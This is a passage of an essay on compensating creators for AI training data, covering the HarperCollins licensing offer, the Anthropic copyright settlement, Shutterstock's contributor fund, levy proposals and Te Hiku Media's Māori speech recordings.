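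In real blood drives, however, rewards have mostly increased donations. In 2013, Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim reviewed field studies of 19 kinds of reward, such as gift cards and T-shirts, and found that 18 of them increased donations. These studies are larger than the Gothenburg experiment and measured actual donations, so I trust them more on whether rewards usually work. The cases of crowding out mostly involve small sums of cash for something people do partly to be, or to look, generous.

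Eighty-two cents for a year of advice is that kind of payment. If Reddit paid by the post instead, it would attract people who write for the money and, increasingly, people who have a chatbot write for them. This would hurt both the forums and the AI companies, because Reddit is selling candid conversation between people with nothing to gain.

Reddit has not paid its writers, though, so Titmuss's argument does not directly apply. A user who explains how to fix a boiler is still making a gift, and if she stops, it is probably because her gift was used in a way she did not intend. Payment to an intermediary is not enough to make people stop giving. The American Red Cross charges hospitals for donated blood, and many donors carry on because the charge covers the cost of collecting and testing it and the blood reaches a patient. A donor who found that his blood had gone into an expensive face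 cream might never donate again. Unsplash gave its data set away, so its photographers had even less reason to object to payment, but the use of their pictures had changed.

The charity option in Gothenburg suggests a way for Reddit to share the money without paying individuals. If Reddit gave its communities 25% of Google's fee, matching the percentage that Le Monde's journalists receive, they would get $15 million a year, or about $150 for each of 100,000 subreddits. Moderators could pool the money for better tools, or vote to give it to a cause their members care about. This would suit people who feel that Reddit has profited unfairly from their work, but a programmer who deleted her answers because she did not want to help build a chatbot would need a way to keep her posts out of the sale.

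## Book licences and the Anthropic settlement

Publishers have more reason to ask authors for permission than Reddit has to ask its users. An ordinary contract with a trade publisher covers the book and excerpts from it, and leaves all other rights with the author. A publisher that wants to sell the text as training data therefore needs a new agreement. In November 2024 HarperCollins became the first of the five biggest American trade publishers to seek one, offering to pay authors who agreed. Authors can also seek payment by suing after their books have been used. In 2025 Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle such a lawsuit.

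### An offer authors could refuse

HarperCollins wrote to thousands of authors on behalf of an AI company that wanted to train on some of the publisher's older nonfiction books. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, said in its notice *HarperCollins AI Licensing Deal* that the company would pay $5,000 a title, split equally between author and publisher. Publishers Weekly (2024) reported that the licence would last three years and that the author's $2,500 would not count against royalties. The AI company also accepted limits on what its model could reproduce, including a cap of 200 consecutive words, and promised not to scrape pirate websites.

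Authors were included in the deal only if they agreed, but many academic authors had no such choice. The Bookseller reports complaints that Taylor & Francis, Wiley and Oxford University Press licensed books without letting authors opt out, whereas Cambridge University Press asked 20,000 authors for permission.

HarperCollins did not name the buyer, so its authors had less information than they needed. Bloomberg, citing an anonymous source, said it was Microsoft. Robert Gottlieb, chairman of the literary agency Trident Media Group, told Publishers Weekly that he could hardly imagine putting such a deal to an author without knowing who the buyer was. He also doubted the value of a three-year limit, since nobody can untrain a model.

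Some authors objected to the offer regardless of its terms. Daniel Kibblesmith, who wrote the picture book *Santa's Husband*, posted it online with the comment "Abominable."

The Authors Guild praised HarperCollins for asking authors' permission but objected to the split. It argued that a publisher acts much like an agent in such deals, and should keep only an agent's fee plus the cost of any extra work, such as preparing the files. At the usual 15% commission, the author would get $4,250 before those costs.

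### The ruling on Anthropic's two libraries

The thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two nonfiction authors, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic in 2024. The company had downloaded more than seven million books from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and the Pirate Library Mirror. Later it spent millions of dollars on printed books, many of them second-hand, then cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

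Anthropic's defence was fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without a licence. A judge weighs the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude was fair use. His summary, reproduced by the Canadian copyright lawyer Barry Sookman (2025), calls the training "exceedingly transformative", meaning that it put the books to a very different purpose. Alsup also accepted the scanning of the printed books, since Anthropic had only replaced a paper copy it owned with a digital one. He rejected the defence for the pirated copies that Anthropic kept in a permanent central library.

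Alsup doubted that training could ever excuse piracy, even if a company deleted the files straight afterwards. But he did not have to decide this, because Anthropic had kept pirated books even after deciding never to train on them again. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), a site that follows AI copyright cases, reproduces the relevant passages.

That left a trial over piracy, set for December 2025. American law lets courts award statutory damages without proof of financial loss. These usually start at $750 a work and can reach $150,000 for wilful infringement. For the 482,460 works eventually in the case, the total could have ranged from $362 million to $72 billion. The company settled for $1.5 billion, about 2% of the maximum.

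### Who received the money

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case, approved the settlement on 20 July 2026. Under the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), a book needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent to qualify. Its owner also had to have registered it with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication.

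These rules excluded most of what Anthropic took. Writer Beware, a site that warns authors about bad deals, notes in *The Anthropic Class Action Settlement* that the settlement covers fewer than 500,000 of about seven million works. Some of the seven million were duplicates, but many authors missed out because nobody had registered their books. The registration requirement reflects the law on statutory damages, which generally requires early registration. It has little to do with how much a book helped Anthropic or how badly the piracy wronged its author. The judge turned down several Italian publishers that asked to join, though they keep the right to sue.

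Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) cites a calculation by the novelist Courtney Milan that $1.378 billion was left for the 440,490 claimed works, or $3,127 each, after other costs and the lawyers' fees, which the judge had cut to about $102 million. Claims covered 91.3% of the eligible works, compared with a typical claim rate of about 10% in class actions.

One dissatisfied author and three law firms seeking a share of the fees appealed in August, but payments went ahead. The Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* put the first instalment at $2,203.56 a work, due in the week of 23 November. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins*, reported that week that the money had begun to arrive. The remaining 30% or so depends on a final deposit that Anthropic must make within 30 days of its stock market listing, which took place in mid-November.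 Owners who disagree about how to split the payment for a work have to wait.

For trade and university press books still under contract, the author and publisher split the money evenly by default, each receiving about $1,564 per book. Lawyers chose this split because many publishing contracts divide money from copyright suits that way. It is lucrative for publishers with many titles. Bloomsbury has 14,087 in the settlement and stands to receive about $21 million.

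An author who has recovered the rights to a book, or who published it herself, is entitled to the whole sum. But according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), many authors logged in to the claims website and found publishers claiming shares they had no right to.

Textbook authors, about a quarter of the class, have no default split, so their contracts decide their share. Kim Pawlak, who runs the Textbook and Academic Authors Association, wrote to the court in October that many publishers were claiming 85% to 95% (Albanese, 2026, *In Letter to the Court, Textbook Authors Complain of Unfair Process*). That would leave an author with between $156 and $469. Pawlak pointed out that publishers wrote the contracts, which are long and don't mention AI training or class settlements. Hiring a lawyer would probably cost more than the author could win, while a publisher can spread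 the cost over thousands of claims. A court-appointed official, the special master, decides any dispute the two sides can't settle, and neither side can appeal the decision.

Publishers also caused some of the exclusions. Many contracts require the publisher to register the copyright, and some publishers forgot. Macmillan has offered to compensate its authors for payments they lost in this way.

### What Anthropic paid for

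The $3,127 settles claims over past copying. Authors can still sue over anything Claude writes, and over anything Anthropic has done since 25 August 2025. Anthropic must destroy the pirated files. It told the court that it had not used the two pirate collections to train any model it had released commercially. If that is right, authors received the money because Anthropic had downloaded and stored their books, and the claim did not depend on Claude's commercial success.

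Anthropic also did not buy permission to train in future, and on Alsup's reasoning it did not need any. A student who steals a textbook and pays damages has settled for the theft, but he never needed the author's permission to learn from the book, and he can buy a copy to go on studying. Anthropic can likewise buy and scan a book from the settlement list, and its author will have no more say than before.

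Besides money, several authors asked Martínez-Olguín for a licensing scheme, credit in Claude's answers, the deletion of models, or an end to training on scanned books. She overruled them all because these requests went beyond the settlement. The Authors Guild stresses that Alsup let the class sue only over piracy, so his finding about training binds only Bartz, Graeber and Johnson. Other authors could still argue in court that training needs a licence, although they have given up claims over Anthropic's earlier copying.

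The way authors joined the settlement was also closer to Reddit's terms than to HarperCollins's offer, because a class action binds every member who does not leave in time. The court accepted 350 opt-outs covering 1,802 works. Donald Passman, an entertainment lawyer in Beverly Hills, asked to leave on 30 June 2026, more than four months late. The judge refused because the administrator had sent him three notices. She made an exception for the Mexican novelist Laura Esquivel, who had suffered a stroke and could not understand the notice, and for her nephew and co-author. Courts accept binding people by default because most would never bring such a claim alone. It is a weak form of consent, but it settles a wrong already done, and authors who disliked the terms could opt out and keep their right to sue.

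### Why the ruling lowers the price of a licence

A company will not pay much for permission it can do without. Suppose it can buy and scan a book for $30 and thinks there is a one-in-five chance that higher courts will reject Alsup's view and make it pay $3,000 for each book it used. The expected cost of that risk is $600 a book, so a licence that removes both costs is worth $630 to the company. HarperCollins's buyer agreed to pay $5,000 a book seven months before the ruling, when the legal risk looked greater.

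The company may pay extra for clean files, good publicity or the right to quote passages in its answers. Even so, an author who insists on $5,000 is asking for eight times what the permission is worth in this example. If an author refuses, the company may buy a second-hand copy, which earns her no royalty. The Authors Guild values licensing because it lets authors say no, but refusing has little effect if a company can lawfully train on the book anyway.

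Alsup also ruled that authors cannot count lost fees for training licences as harm to their market, because the law does not entitle them to the market for such licences. This rules out the obvious argument that a company which trains without paying deprives authors of the $5,000 it might have paid.

The Copyright Alliance's *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message*, from a group that represents copyright owners, criticises Alsup for passing too quickly over the effect on the market. Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026), in *No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training*, go further, arguing that a company breaks the law when it copies a book without a licence, whatever its model later produces, just as a thief who returns stolen goods has still committed theft. They also deny that training is transformative, because a model that writes prose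 competes for the same readers as the books. Their position assumes that unlicensed training infringes copyright, and Alsup disagreed with them on that point.

Other judges have reasoned differently from Alsup. Two days after his ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided a similar case, *Kadrey v. Meta*, in the same federal district. Meta won, but only because the authors had offered too little evidence. Chhabria thought that unlicensed training would be unlawful in many cases, because models could flood the market with competing works. Like Alsup, he refused to count lost licence fees as harm. In November 2025 a court in Munich ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, the German music rights society. It held that a model that has memorised song lyrics contains copies of them, and that Europe's exception for text and data mining does not cover those copies. The same month, in Getty Images'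 case against Stability AI, the High Court in London held that an image generator that does not store the pictures it learned from is not itself an infringing copy.

So a licence still protects companies while the law is uncertain, and they still sign them. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) puts the number of content deals at about 280 by April 2026 and cites a count of 97 American copyright suits against AI companies. In March 2026 the White House said that training is fair use and that Congress should leave the question to the courts, while a bill in the Senate would make companies liable unless they get explicit consent. If the companies win in the higher courts, the price of a licence could fall close to that of a used paperback.

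### What text is worth

Prices that depend on legal risk are a poor guide to what would be fair. In a 2025 paper, *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM Should Be Its Training Data*, the computer scientists Nikhil Kandpal and Colin Raffel instead estimated what it would cost to pay people to write the training text of 64 language models, released between 2016 and 2024, from scratch. Even at deliberately low wages, the text would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models.

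A simplified version of the calculation, with invented round numbers, shows why the gap is so large. Writing ten trillion words at 1,000 words an hour would take ten billion hours. Paying the writers $4 an hour would cost $40 billion, which is 200 times the $200 million that training a model on the text might cost.

The estimate depends on some large assumptions. It prices the text as if someone had commissioned it for the model, but people wrote most of it for other reasons. Novelists wrote for paying readers, and people on forums wrote to help or to argue. Training a model also does not use up the text, so there is no obvious reason for one AI company to bear the whole cost of writing it. Finally, any company commissioning text at that price would order fewer than ten trillion words.

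The same calculation prices a book at the same rate per word as a forum post. At 1,000 words an hour and $4 an hour, a 100,000-word book takes 100 hours and costs $400 to write, so the settlement paid almost eight times its cost. Few authors would find that estimate realistic. If a history book takes 1,000 hours to research and write, it costs $20,000 at $20 an hour, and HarperCollins's buyer offered a quarter of that. Assuming low wages is cautious when estimating the cost of the whole data set, but it is a poor guide to what an individual author should receive.

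AI companies prefer to value a book by how much it improves a model. In the *Kadrey* case, Meta relied on an expert who found that a single book changed its model's scores on standard tests by less than 0.06%, which the company called no different from noise. By this argument, a fair price for a book that adds nothing measurable is close to zero.

The expert's figure may well be right, but it doesn't settle the price, because a company that can do without any one book still needs a great many of them, just as Google needs a great many Reddit comments. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, Alsup reasoned in his ruling that Anthropic did not need any particular work, but that training reasonably required large quantities of high-quality text. The question is then how to divide the value of the whole collection.

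Dividing the money among more books quickly lowers the payment for each. If a company with $20 billion in revenue set aside 1% for books each year, the owners of five million books would get $40 a book, and the owners of the 482,460 books on the settlement list would get $415 a book. The settlement paid $3,127 a work partly because so few works qualified. If the fund had covered all seven million pirated copies, it would have paid about $197 for each.

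Neither method gives a fair price by itself. Authors arguably deserve substantial payment because of what a book costs to write, but each book has so little effect that an author bargaining alone probably couldn't get it. HarperCollins's authors did as well as they did partly because a large publisher bargained for many of them at once.

### Payment without permission

In 1972 the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed distinguished two ways of protecting what people own. Under a property rule, anyone who wants to take something must first agree on a price with its owner. Under a liability rule, they may take it without the owner's agreement if they pay a price that a public body sets. HarperCollins offered its authors the protection of a property rule, while several proposals for AI training would give writers that of a liability rule.

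Authors are already subject to a liability rule in public libraries. When someone borrows a book from a British public library, the government pays the author a few pence, up to £6,600 a year. The government sets the rate, the British Library distributes the money, and authors cannot forbid the loan. Most are glad of the money. But a library loan may lead the reader to buy another of the author's books, while an AI company may use the book to build something that competes with the author.

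In *Consent and Compensation*, the law professors Pasquale and Sun (2024) propose a levy on AI companies and a limited right for copyright owners to refuse the use of their work. A central authority would charge the levy, and owners whose work the companies had used without a licence would share the proceeds. If an owner opted out, the companies would have to remove that owner's works from their databases. Pasquale and Sun would start with the largest companies. They think AI firms would benefit too, because models depend on new human writing and free copying threatens the supply.

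Their opt-out would come late, because it applies only after someone has documented an infringement. Companies rarely publish lists of the books they use, so a novelist may not know that hers was among them. If courts accept that training on purchased books is fair use, there may be no infringement to document, and legislators would have to give her the right to object on some other basis. Removing her book from a database also does nothing about models already trained on it. The levy would work better than the opt-out in these cases, because a writer could be paid from it without proving that a company broke the law.

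In December 2025 a committee convened by India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade proposed a mandatory licence that would let AI developers train on any work to which they had lawful access, with no right for copyright owners to refuse. Developers would pay a share of their revenue once they earned money from their models. A government-appointed panel would set the rate, which the courts could review. A single non-profit body run by rights holders' organisations would collect the money and distribute it, including to writers who belonged to none of them. Nasscom, which represents Indian technology companies, dissented and preferred to let developers mine text for free unless the owner had opted out.

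Under the Indian plan, writers would not have to find out who had used their work, and developers would not have to conduct millions of negotiations, which would help small firms that cannot afford lawyers. But Kibblesmith would have had to accept payment for something he found abominable, and he could have refused only by not publishing. The panel would also have great power over writers' income. If it set the rate too low, writers could not respond by withholding their work, as a union would.

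Collective licensing leaves more of the bargaining to writers. A society that represents many authors negotiates a single fee with the user and divides it among them. In the voluntary form, a writer can refuse by not joining or by leaving her work out of the licence. The Nordic countries have long used an extended form, in which a society that represents enough of a field may also license the work of non-members, who can usually opt out.

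Pamela Samuelson, a copyright scholar at the University of California, Berkeley, is among those who doubt that collective licensing suits AI training. Training sets mix novels with recipes, software and forum posts, and most of the people who wrote them belong to no collecting society. Each person's share would often be too small to be worth sending. A society also has little leverage if its customers think the law already lets them train for free, so court rulings that weaken individual authors also weaken voluntary licensing.

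Jurcys and Fenwick would rather make individual bargaining cheaper. They propose that AI agents negotiate permission, credit and payment on behalf of creators and users. The agents would be supervised because they could collude or fail to coordinate. Authors could still refuse, but their agents would have the same weak bargaining position as they do.

The Anthropic settlement is strong evidence that companies could ask and pay the owners of registered books. Companies that want to pay without asking usually argue that asking everyone is impossible, and President Trump said in 2025 that a successful AI programme could not pay for every article and book because "it's not doable". But the settlement administrator's notices reached people connected with 99.5% of the works on the list, and it expected its whole job to cost about $15 million, or $31 a work. Finding the owners of unregistered books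 would be harder, and finding everyone who has posted on a forum harder still. A law could reasonably require companies to ask book authors for permission and pay a levy for everything else, but companies would then have a reason to train on the material they could use without asking.

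## Shutterstock's payments to the photographers it competes with

A levy on AI companies would give writers a continuing share of the money their work helps to earn. Photographers who sell through Shutterstock, an American stock agency, already have something similar. Shutterstock sells customers the right to use pictures from its library and pays the photographers a royalty. It also licenses the pictures as training data and sells AI-generated pictures, and it describes its "evolution into a full-spectrum AI company". Its photographers therefore earn money from a technology that competes with them for customers. The payments may not make up for displacement, the loss of a creator's sales or work to an AI system.

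### What triggers a payment

In July 2021 Shutterstock began selling data sets, which are collections of pictures on a theme, such as food or transport, with their keywords and descriptions. It relied on a clause in its contributor terms that let it develop new features and products, much like the clause Adobe used against Gerald Carter. In January 2023 it added a setting that lets contributors keep their work out of future data sets, but not existing ones.

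Shutterstock's Contributor Fund receives money when an AI developer licenses a data set. Shutterstock tells contributors that the fund also receives money when a customer buys a picture from the company's own AI generator. Under its October 2024 rules, contributors together receive an average of 20% of the revenue from data licences. The company divides this according to how much of each person's material the data set contains. If a developer paid $1 million for a data set and one photographer had supplied 1% of it, she would get about $2,000. On ordinary sales, Shutterstock pays contributors between 15% and 40% of the price.

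The formula takes no account of how much a picture taught the model or what it cost to take. Contributors also cannot check the result, because their accounts show a single sum from the fund and do not list the data sets. Payments arrive when enough money has built up, which on Shutterstock's 3D marketplace means every three to six months, according to TurboSquid's *What are Shutterstock datasets / data deals?*

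Since June 2023 Shutterstock has also accepted pictures for data licensing alone, including some it rejects for its main library. A photographer can now earn money there even if no customer buys her pictures. *Turn your creativity into income*, a Shutterstock recruitment page, lists "powering AI training" alongside selling pictures as a way to earn.

Shutterstock reported in 2024 that only about 1% of contributors had opted out. This is weak evidence that the other 99% approve, because a photographer who opts out loses the payment and still has to compete with the generator.

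### What photographers have earned

Stock photographer Robert Kneschke asked 58 others what they had received from the fund in May 2023. The median was $0.0069 for each picture in a photographer's portfolio, according to PetaPixel's *Shutterstock May Have Paid Out Over $4 Million* (2023). At that rate, the median portfolio of 2,112 pictures would have earned about $15. An ordinary download pays at least 10 cents, according to Shutterstock's *Why am I still seeing $0.10 earnings at higher levels?*, so a photographer needed about 15 pictures in the fund to earn as much as from one download at the minimum rate. Kneschke multiplied his median by the 615 million pictures in the library to estimate that Shutterstock had paid out $4.24 million. His estimate is based on 58 people who chose to answer, but the payments would have to be many times larger to matter much to a typical contributor.

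Later payments have been larger for at least one photographer. Alex has more than 45,000 pictures across four big agencies. In Brutally Honest Microstock's *Microstock hamster wheel* (2026), he reports AI payments from all his agencies of $125 in 2023, $804 in 2024 and $933 in 2025. He expects to sell about 48% fewer pictures in 2026 than the 10,000 he sold in 2019, and he earns 8.8% less on each. That would cut his income from selling pictures by more than half, even before inflation, and he calls the AI money "an early redundancy payment".

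AI cannot be the only cause of his losses. He says the worst damage at Shutterstock began in 2020, before image generators were widely available, and he blames subscription plans for the falling price of video clips.

Adobe compensates contributors for the training of Firefly, its image generator, with a yearly bonus. It scheduled the fourth for 17 September 2026. The bonus depends on how much of a contributor's work Adobe considered for training in the year to 2 June, and on how many licences that work sold. Adobe sets the amounts at its discretion and says its terms already permitted the training. Contributors cannot opt out. For three months Adobe lowered the minimum withdrawal for recipients from $25 to $1, which suggests that many of the bonuses were small. Because the bonus depends partly on sales, unlike Shutterstock's formula for data licences, a photographer who loses customers to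 Firefly will also tend to get a smaller bonus.

### A platform with two photographers

Higher payments may speed up displacement, even though they seem the obvious remedy. In *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026) found this effect in a mathematical model of a platform that sells both its creators' work and the output of an AI trained on it. They took the idea for their payment rule from Shutterstock's fund.

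In the model, a platform has two photographers, one better than the other. Buyers' tastes are spread evenly along a line with a photographer at each end, and a photograph is worth its quality minus the distance between the buyer's taste and the photographer. If the AI has learned from both photographers, it can match any buyer's taste exactly, and its quality is a base level plus the average of theirs. The platform sets one price for all photographs and another for AI pictures. A photographer stays only if her income covers the cost of staying, and if she leaves, the platform loses her pictures as training data.

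Suppose the weaker photographer's quality is 0.5, the stronger one's is 0.7, and the AI's base quality is 0. Photographers receive half the revenue from their own sales, and staying costs each of them 0.04 times her quality. If we read the model's units as dollars and imagine a million buyers, the weaker photographer needs $20,000 to stay (0.02 in the model's units) and the stronger one needs $28,000.

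Before the AI arrives, the platform charges 30 cents a photograph. The weaker photographer sells to 20% of buyers and the stronger one to 40%, while the rest buy nothing.

#### When the platform does not pay for training

In the first version of the model, photographers must allow training if they want to sell on the platform, and the platform keeps all the money from AI pictures. An AI picture has a quality of 0.6 and suits everyone, so every buyer would pay up to 60 cents for one, and the platform charges that. Buyers gain nothing from an AI picture at that price, so they choose a photograph whenever it is worth at least its price to them.

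At a price *P*, the weaker photographer's customers are the buyers within 0.5 − *P* of her end of the line. Her income is half of *P* × (0.5 − *P*), which must come to at least 0.02. That is true of any price between 10 and 40 cents, and the platform chooses 40. The general formula, where *q* is her quality, φ the cost parameter (0.04 here) and α the photographers' share of revenue, is:

*P* = [*q* + √(*q*² − 4φ*q*/α)] / 2

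At 40 cents she sells to 10% of buyers, the stronger photographer to 30%, and the AI to the remaining 60%.

The platform would like to raise the price further, because it keeps only 20 cents of a photograph's price but all 60 cents of an AI picture's. It holds back to protect the weaker photographer's sales, because it needs her data. At 41 cents, she would earn $18,450 and leave. Without her pictures the AI would be worse, buyers would have to work harder to get what they wanted from it, and the platform's profit would drop from $440,000 to about $61,000 at most.

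#### When the platform pays

In the second version, photographers may refuse training, and the platform shares half its AI revenue equally between those who allow it. The weaker photographer's share now covers her costs even if nobody buys her photographs, so the platform no longer has to keep them cheap. It keeps half the revenue from both photographs and AI images, and it earns most by charging 65 cents for photographs. When the base quality is 0, this price is a weighted average of the two photographers' qualities, with three-quarters of the weight on the stronger one's.

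No buyer values the weaker photographer's work at more than 50 cents, so she sells nothing. The stronger one keeps the 5% of buyers closest to her, and the AI serves the other 95%, though its pictures are no better or cheaper than before.

| | Before AI | AI without payment | AI with payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker photographer's share of buyers | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Stronger photographer's share | 40% | 30% | 5% |
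| AI's share | none | 60% | 95% |
| Price of a photograph | 30 cents | 40 cents | 65 cents |
| Weaker photographer's income before costs | $30,000 | $20,000 | $142,500 |
| Stronger photographer's income before costs | $60,000 | $60,000 | $158,750 |
| Platform's profit | $90,000 | $440,000 | $301,250 |
| Buyers' gain (value above price paid) | $100,000 | $50,000 | $1,250 |

Both photographers gain from payment, by a total of $221,250 compared with the unpaid version. The platform loses $138,750, and buyers lose $48,750, mostly because photographs cost more. The remaining $33,750 of the photographers' gain is new value, since more people get a picture that suits them exactly. In this example the platform would not choose to pay, so the change would need a law. In March 2026 the European Parliament adopted a resolution that Luo and colleagues cite as a call for payment and a right to opt out.

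The two versions differ more as the AI improves. If its base quality rises from 0 to 0.1, the unpaid photographers keep the same customers and income, while the paid photographers lose every customer but earn $175,000 each.

### Whether the money makes up for the lost customers

For many stock photographers, it probably would. Someone who photographs solar panels because the pictures sell well may not mind whether the money comes from a customer or a data set. In Radin's terms, those sales are fungible. The weaker photographer also earns nearly five times as much as she did before the AI existed.

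But she depends entirely on the platform for that income. The model gives photographers the same 50% share of AI revenue that they get from their own sales, and Luo and colleagues leave it to future research to study a platform that sets the two shares separately. If the platform cut the AI share to 10% and prices didn't change, the weaker photographer would get $28,500. That is slightly less than she earned before AI, but she would stay because it still covers her costs. The platform would make about $529,000, more than it made without paying at all.

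She could hardly resist the cut by refusing to supply data. Nobody wants her photographs at 65 cents, so she would lose the payment and regain no customers. A photographer with customers of her own can take her pictures to another agency, as Alex has begun to do with his aerial work. Real agencies do lower their rates. Alex says Alamy, one of his four agencies, cut its photographers' share from 50% to 40% in 2022. Adobe promises no particular amount.

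The model also leaves out everything about having customers except income. One reader of Alex's blog replied that he had given up stock photography to work directly for clients, which he found more profitable and "also morally better", because he could talk to people who loved his work. A photographer who values that contact loses it when her pictures go only into data sets, even if she earns more.

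Shutterstock divides the money from data sets by volume, which favours photographers with large archives. New photographers have few pictures to license and, in a market like the one in the paid version of the model, few buyers to learn from. Luo and colleagues leave open whether payment for data would keep people producing new work.

### How far real agencies resemble the model

The model has only two photographers and the platform needs both, so the unpaid one can protect their sales by being ready to leave. Few real photographers have that power. Shutterstock's library had 615 million pictures in 2023, and losing one contributor would barely affect the company. Unpaid photographers could protect their sales this way only if a great many of them were ready to leave together.

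Luo and colleagues also assume that a photographer who leaves takes her data with her, and they acknowledge that the effect may be weaker if the platform has permanent rights. Shutterstock's opt-out covers only future data sets, and Adobe offers no opt-out. An agency that can keep using the pictures has little reason to protect the sales of photographers it doesn't pay, so those photographers could lose their customers and get nothing. In that case payment would not cause the displacement, and the argument for paying photographers would be stronger than in the model.

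New terms that take effect on 16 December will let Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, and its partners train AI on sellers' content without paying for it. Okeke (2026), in *What Etsy sellers must know about new AI training rules*, reports that some artists closed shops they had run for years. On 23 November Etsy added a promise not to train AI "designed to replace your creativity". As in the model, sellers' departures, or the bad publicity around them, led the company to offer some protection for their trade. But the terms contain no explicit opt-out from AI training, and the licence sellers grant Etsy is perpetual and irrevocable, so those who leave may not be able to withdraw content they have already posted.

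In the model, the AI also can't sell without the photographers' pictures. Real customers can use image generators from companies that have never paid Shutterstock, and those generators take sales from photographers whatever Shutterstock does. The model's result also depends on the AI making it easy to get a good picture. In the example, if that took each buyer effort worth more than about 24 cents, the platform would lower the price of photographs and the weaker photographer would regain some customers.

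Shutterstock's recent results look different from the paid version of the model, in which photographers earn more from data as they sell fewer photographs. Revenue from the part of its business that includes data licensing was 47% lower in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier (Shutterstock, 2026), 16% lower in the second (Shutterstock, 2026) and 76% lower in the third (secwatch.observer, *Shutterstock Q3 revenue falls 33% to $173.9M*, 2026). Revenue from selling content to customers also fell in all three quarters, by 12%, 17% and 19%. Customers paid for 90.9 million downloads in the third quarter, down from 111.7 million.

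Shutterstock blamed the decline in content sales in the first half of the year mainly on difficulty winning new customers. Its data revenue depends on when it delivers the files, so one quarter's figure reveals little about the trend. Over nine months, however, content revenue, which generates royalties, fell by roughly $96 million, and data revenue, which supplies the fund, fell by roughly $80 million. Photographers may be losing customers to AI companies whose sales earn them nothing, and a fund drawn from Shutterstock's own revenue cannot cover that loss.

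### What creative workers want besides payment

Creators' demand for payment is strong. *Dream Machine* (Woodbridge and O'Hare, 2026) describes a British government consultation on copyright and AI. Of the 10,112 people and organisations that used its online form, 88% wanted AI companies to license works in every case, and only 3% supported the government's preferred opt-out system. People who answer consultations tend to feel strongly, so the figures do not represent all creators.

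*Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues, 2025), a smaller study, examined whether the slogan "consent, credit, compensation" covers what creative workers need. The researchers held hour-long interviews with 20 people who earned money from visual art and design, writing or programming. They first tested their questions on two designers and a writer, and adjusted them to cover what those three wanted to know about other people's experiences. Twenty interviews cannot show how common a view is, but they can reveal complications that a consultation form would miss.

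Kyi and colleagues found that the three demands protect creative workers less straightforwardly than the public debate suggests. Their interviewees also wanted protections that governments, companies, publishers and platforms did not yet provide. The researchers conclude that rules for AI may not be able to address all the disruption to creative work. In their view, copyright gives workers legal grounds to complain, but workers mainly want to protect their careers.

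Shutterstock's arrangement partly meets the three demands but doesn't protect careers. Contributors can refuse to be in future data sets, and those who take part are paid. They get no credit, because Shutterstock never tells the developers who took the pictures. Credit matters to creative workers, who will accept less money in return for it, according to research that Kyi and colleagues cite. But even if developers published every name, few customers would find a photographer through a list of millions.

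The three demands also do little about job losses. In a 2024 survey of creative-industry executives, also cited by Kyi and colleagues, 75% thought generative AI would eliminate, reduce or merge jobs. An illustrator who refuses to license her drawings may still lose her job to a model trained on other people's. Payment for her old drawings would give her some income, but it would not bring her new commissions or give beginners junior jobs in which to learn the trade.

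Monica Boța-Moisin coined the slogan in 2017, before the current image generators and chatbots, to protect the cultural property of Indigenous peoples rather than individual careers.

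## A Māori broadcaster's refusal to sell speech recordings

Cultural property in Boța-Moisin's sense belongs to a whole people, so no single member can sell it the way a photographer can sell a picture. Te Hiku Media, a radio station in Kaitaia in the far north of New Zealand, applies this idea to recordings of te reo Māori, the Māori language. In 2018 it collected hundreds of hours of speech from volunteers and used the recordings to build its own speech recognition software. It has since turned away companies that wanted them.

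### Ten days of recordings

Te Hiku has broadcast since 1990 and belongs to five iwi, or tribes. Its archive holds thousands of hours of audio, including interviews with elders who grew up speaking te reo Māori. Te Hiku wanted to show learners a transcript beside each interview, but few people knew the language well enough to write one.

Software could do the job, but it would first have to learn from recordings paired with the correct text, which Te Hiku lacked. So its staff wrote sentences covering all the sounds of the language and asked people to read them aloud, which even beginners could do.

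Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022) describes the competition that followed. Te Hiku offered $5,000 to the community group that sent in the most recordings, and canoe-racing teams and dance troupes joined in. Within ten days, about 2,500 people had made some 200,000 recordings, or 310 hours of speech. The average volunteer recorded less than eight minutes, but a teacher named Te Mihinga Komene recorded 4,000 phrases. She said Te Hiku had promised to act as guardian of the recordings, which the speakers would still own.

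Te Hiku trained its software on these recordings, starting from an open-source model made by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. The first version was 86% accurate. An IEEE Spectrum article republished by Telkom University (2026) reports 92% accuracy for te reo and 82% for bilingual speech. If the tests were comparable, the error rate for te reo fell by nearly half. Te Hiku also built an app that corrects learners' pronunciation, and in 2019 it won a $13 million government grant for Papa Reo, a platform meant to help smaller Indigenous peoples build similar tools.

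### Lionbridge's offer

Soon after the competition, the American translation company Lionbridge began looking for te reo speakers to record, reportedly for about $45 an hour. According to *How AI is helping revitalise indigenous languages*, an article from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), the company wanted the audio for real-time translation, and Te Hiku's team called the request "indigenous data theft".

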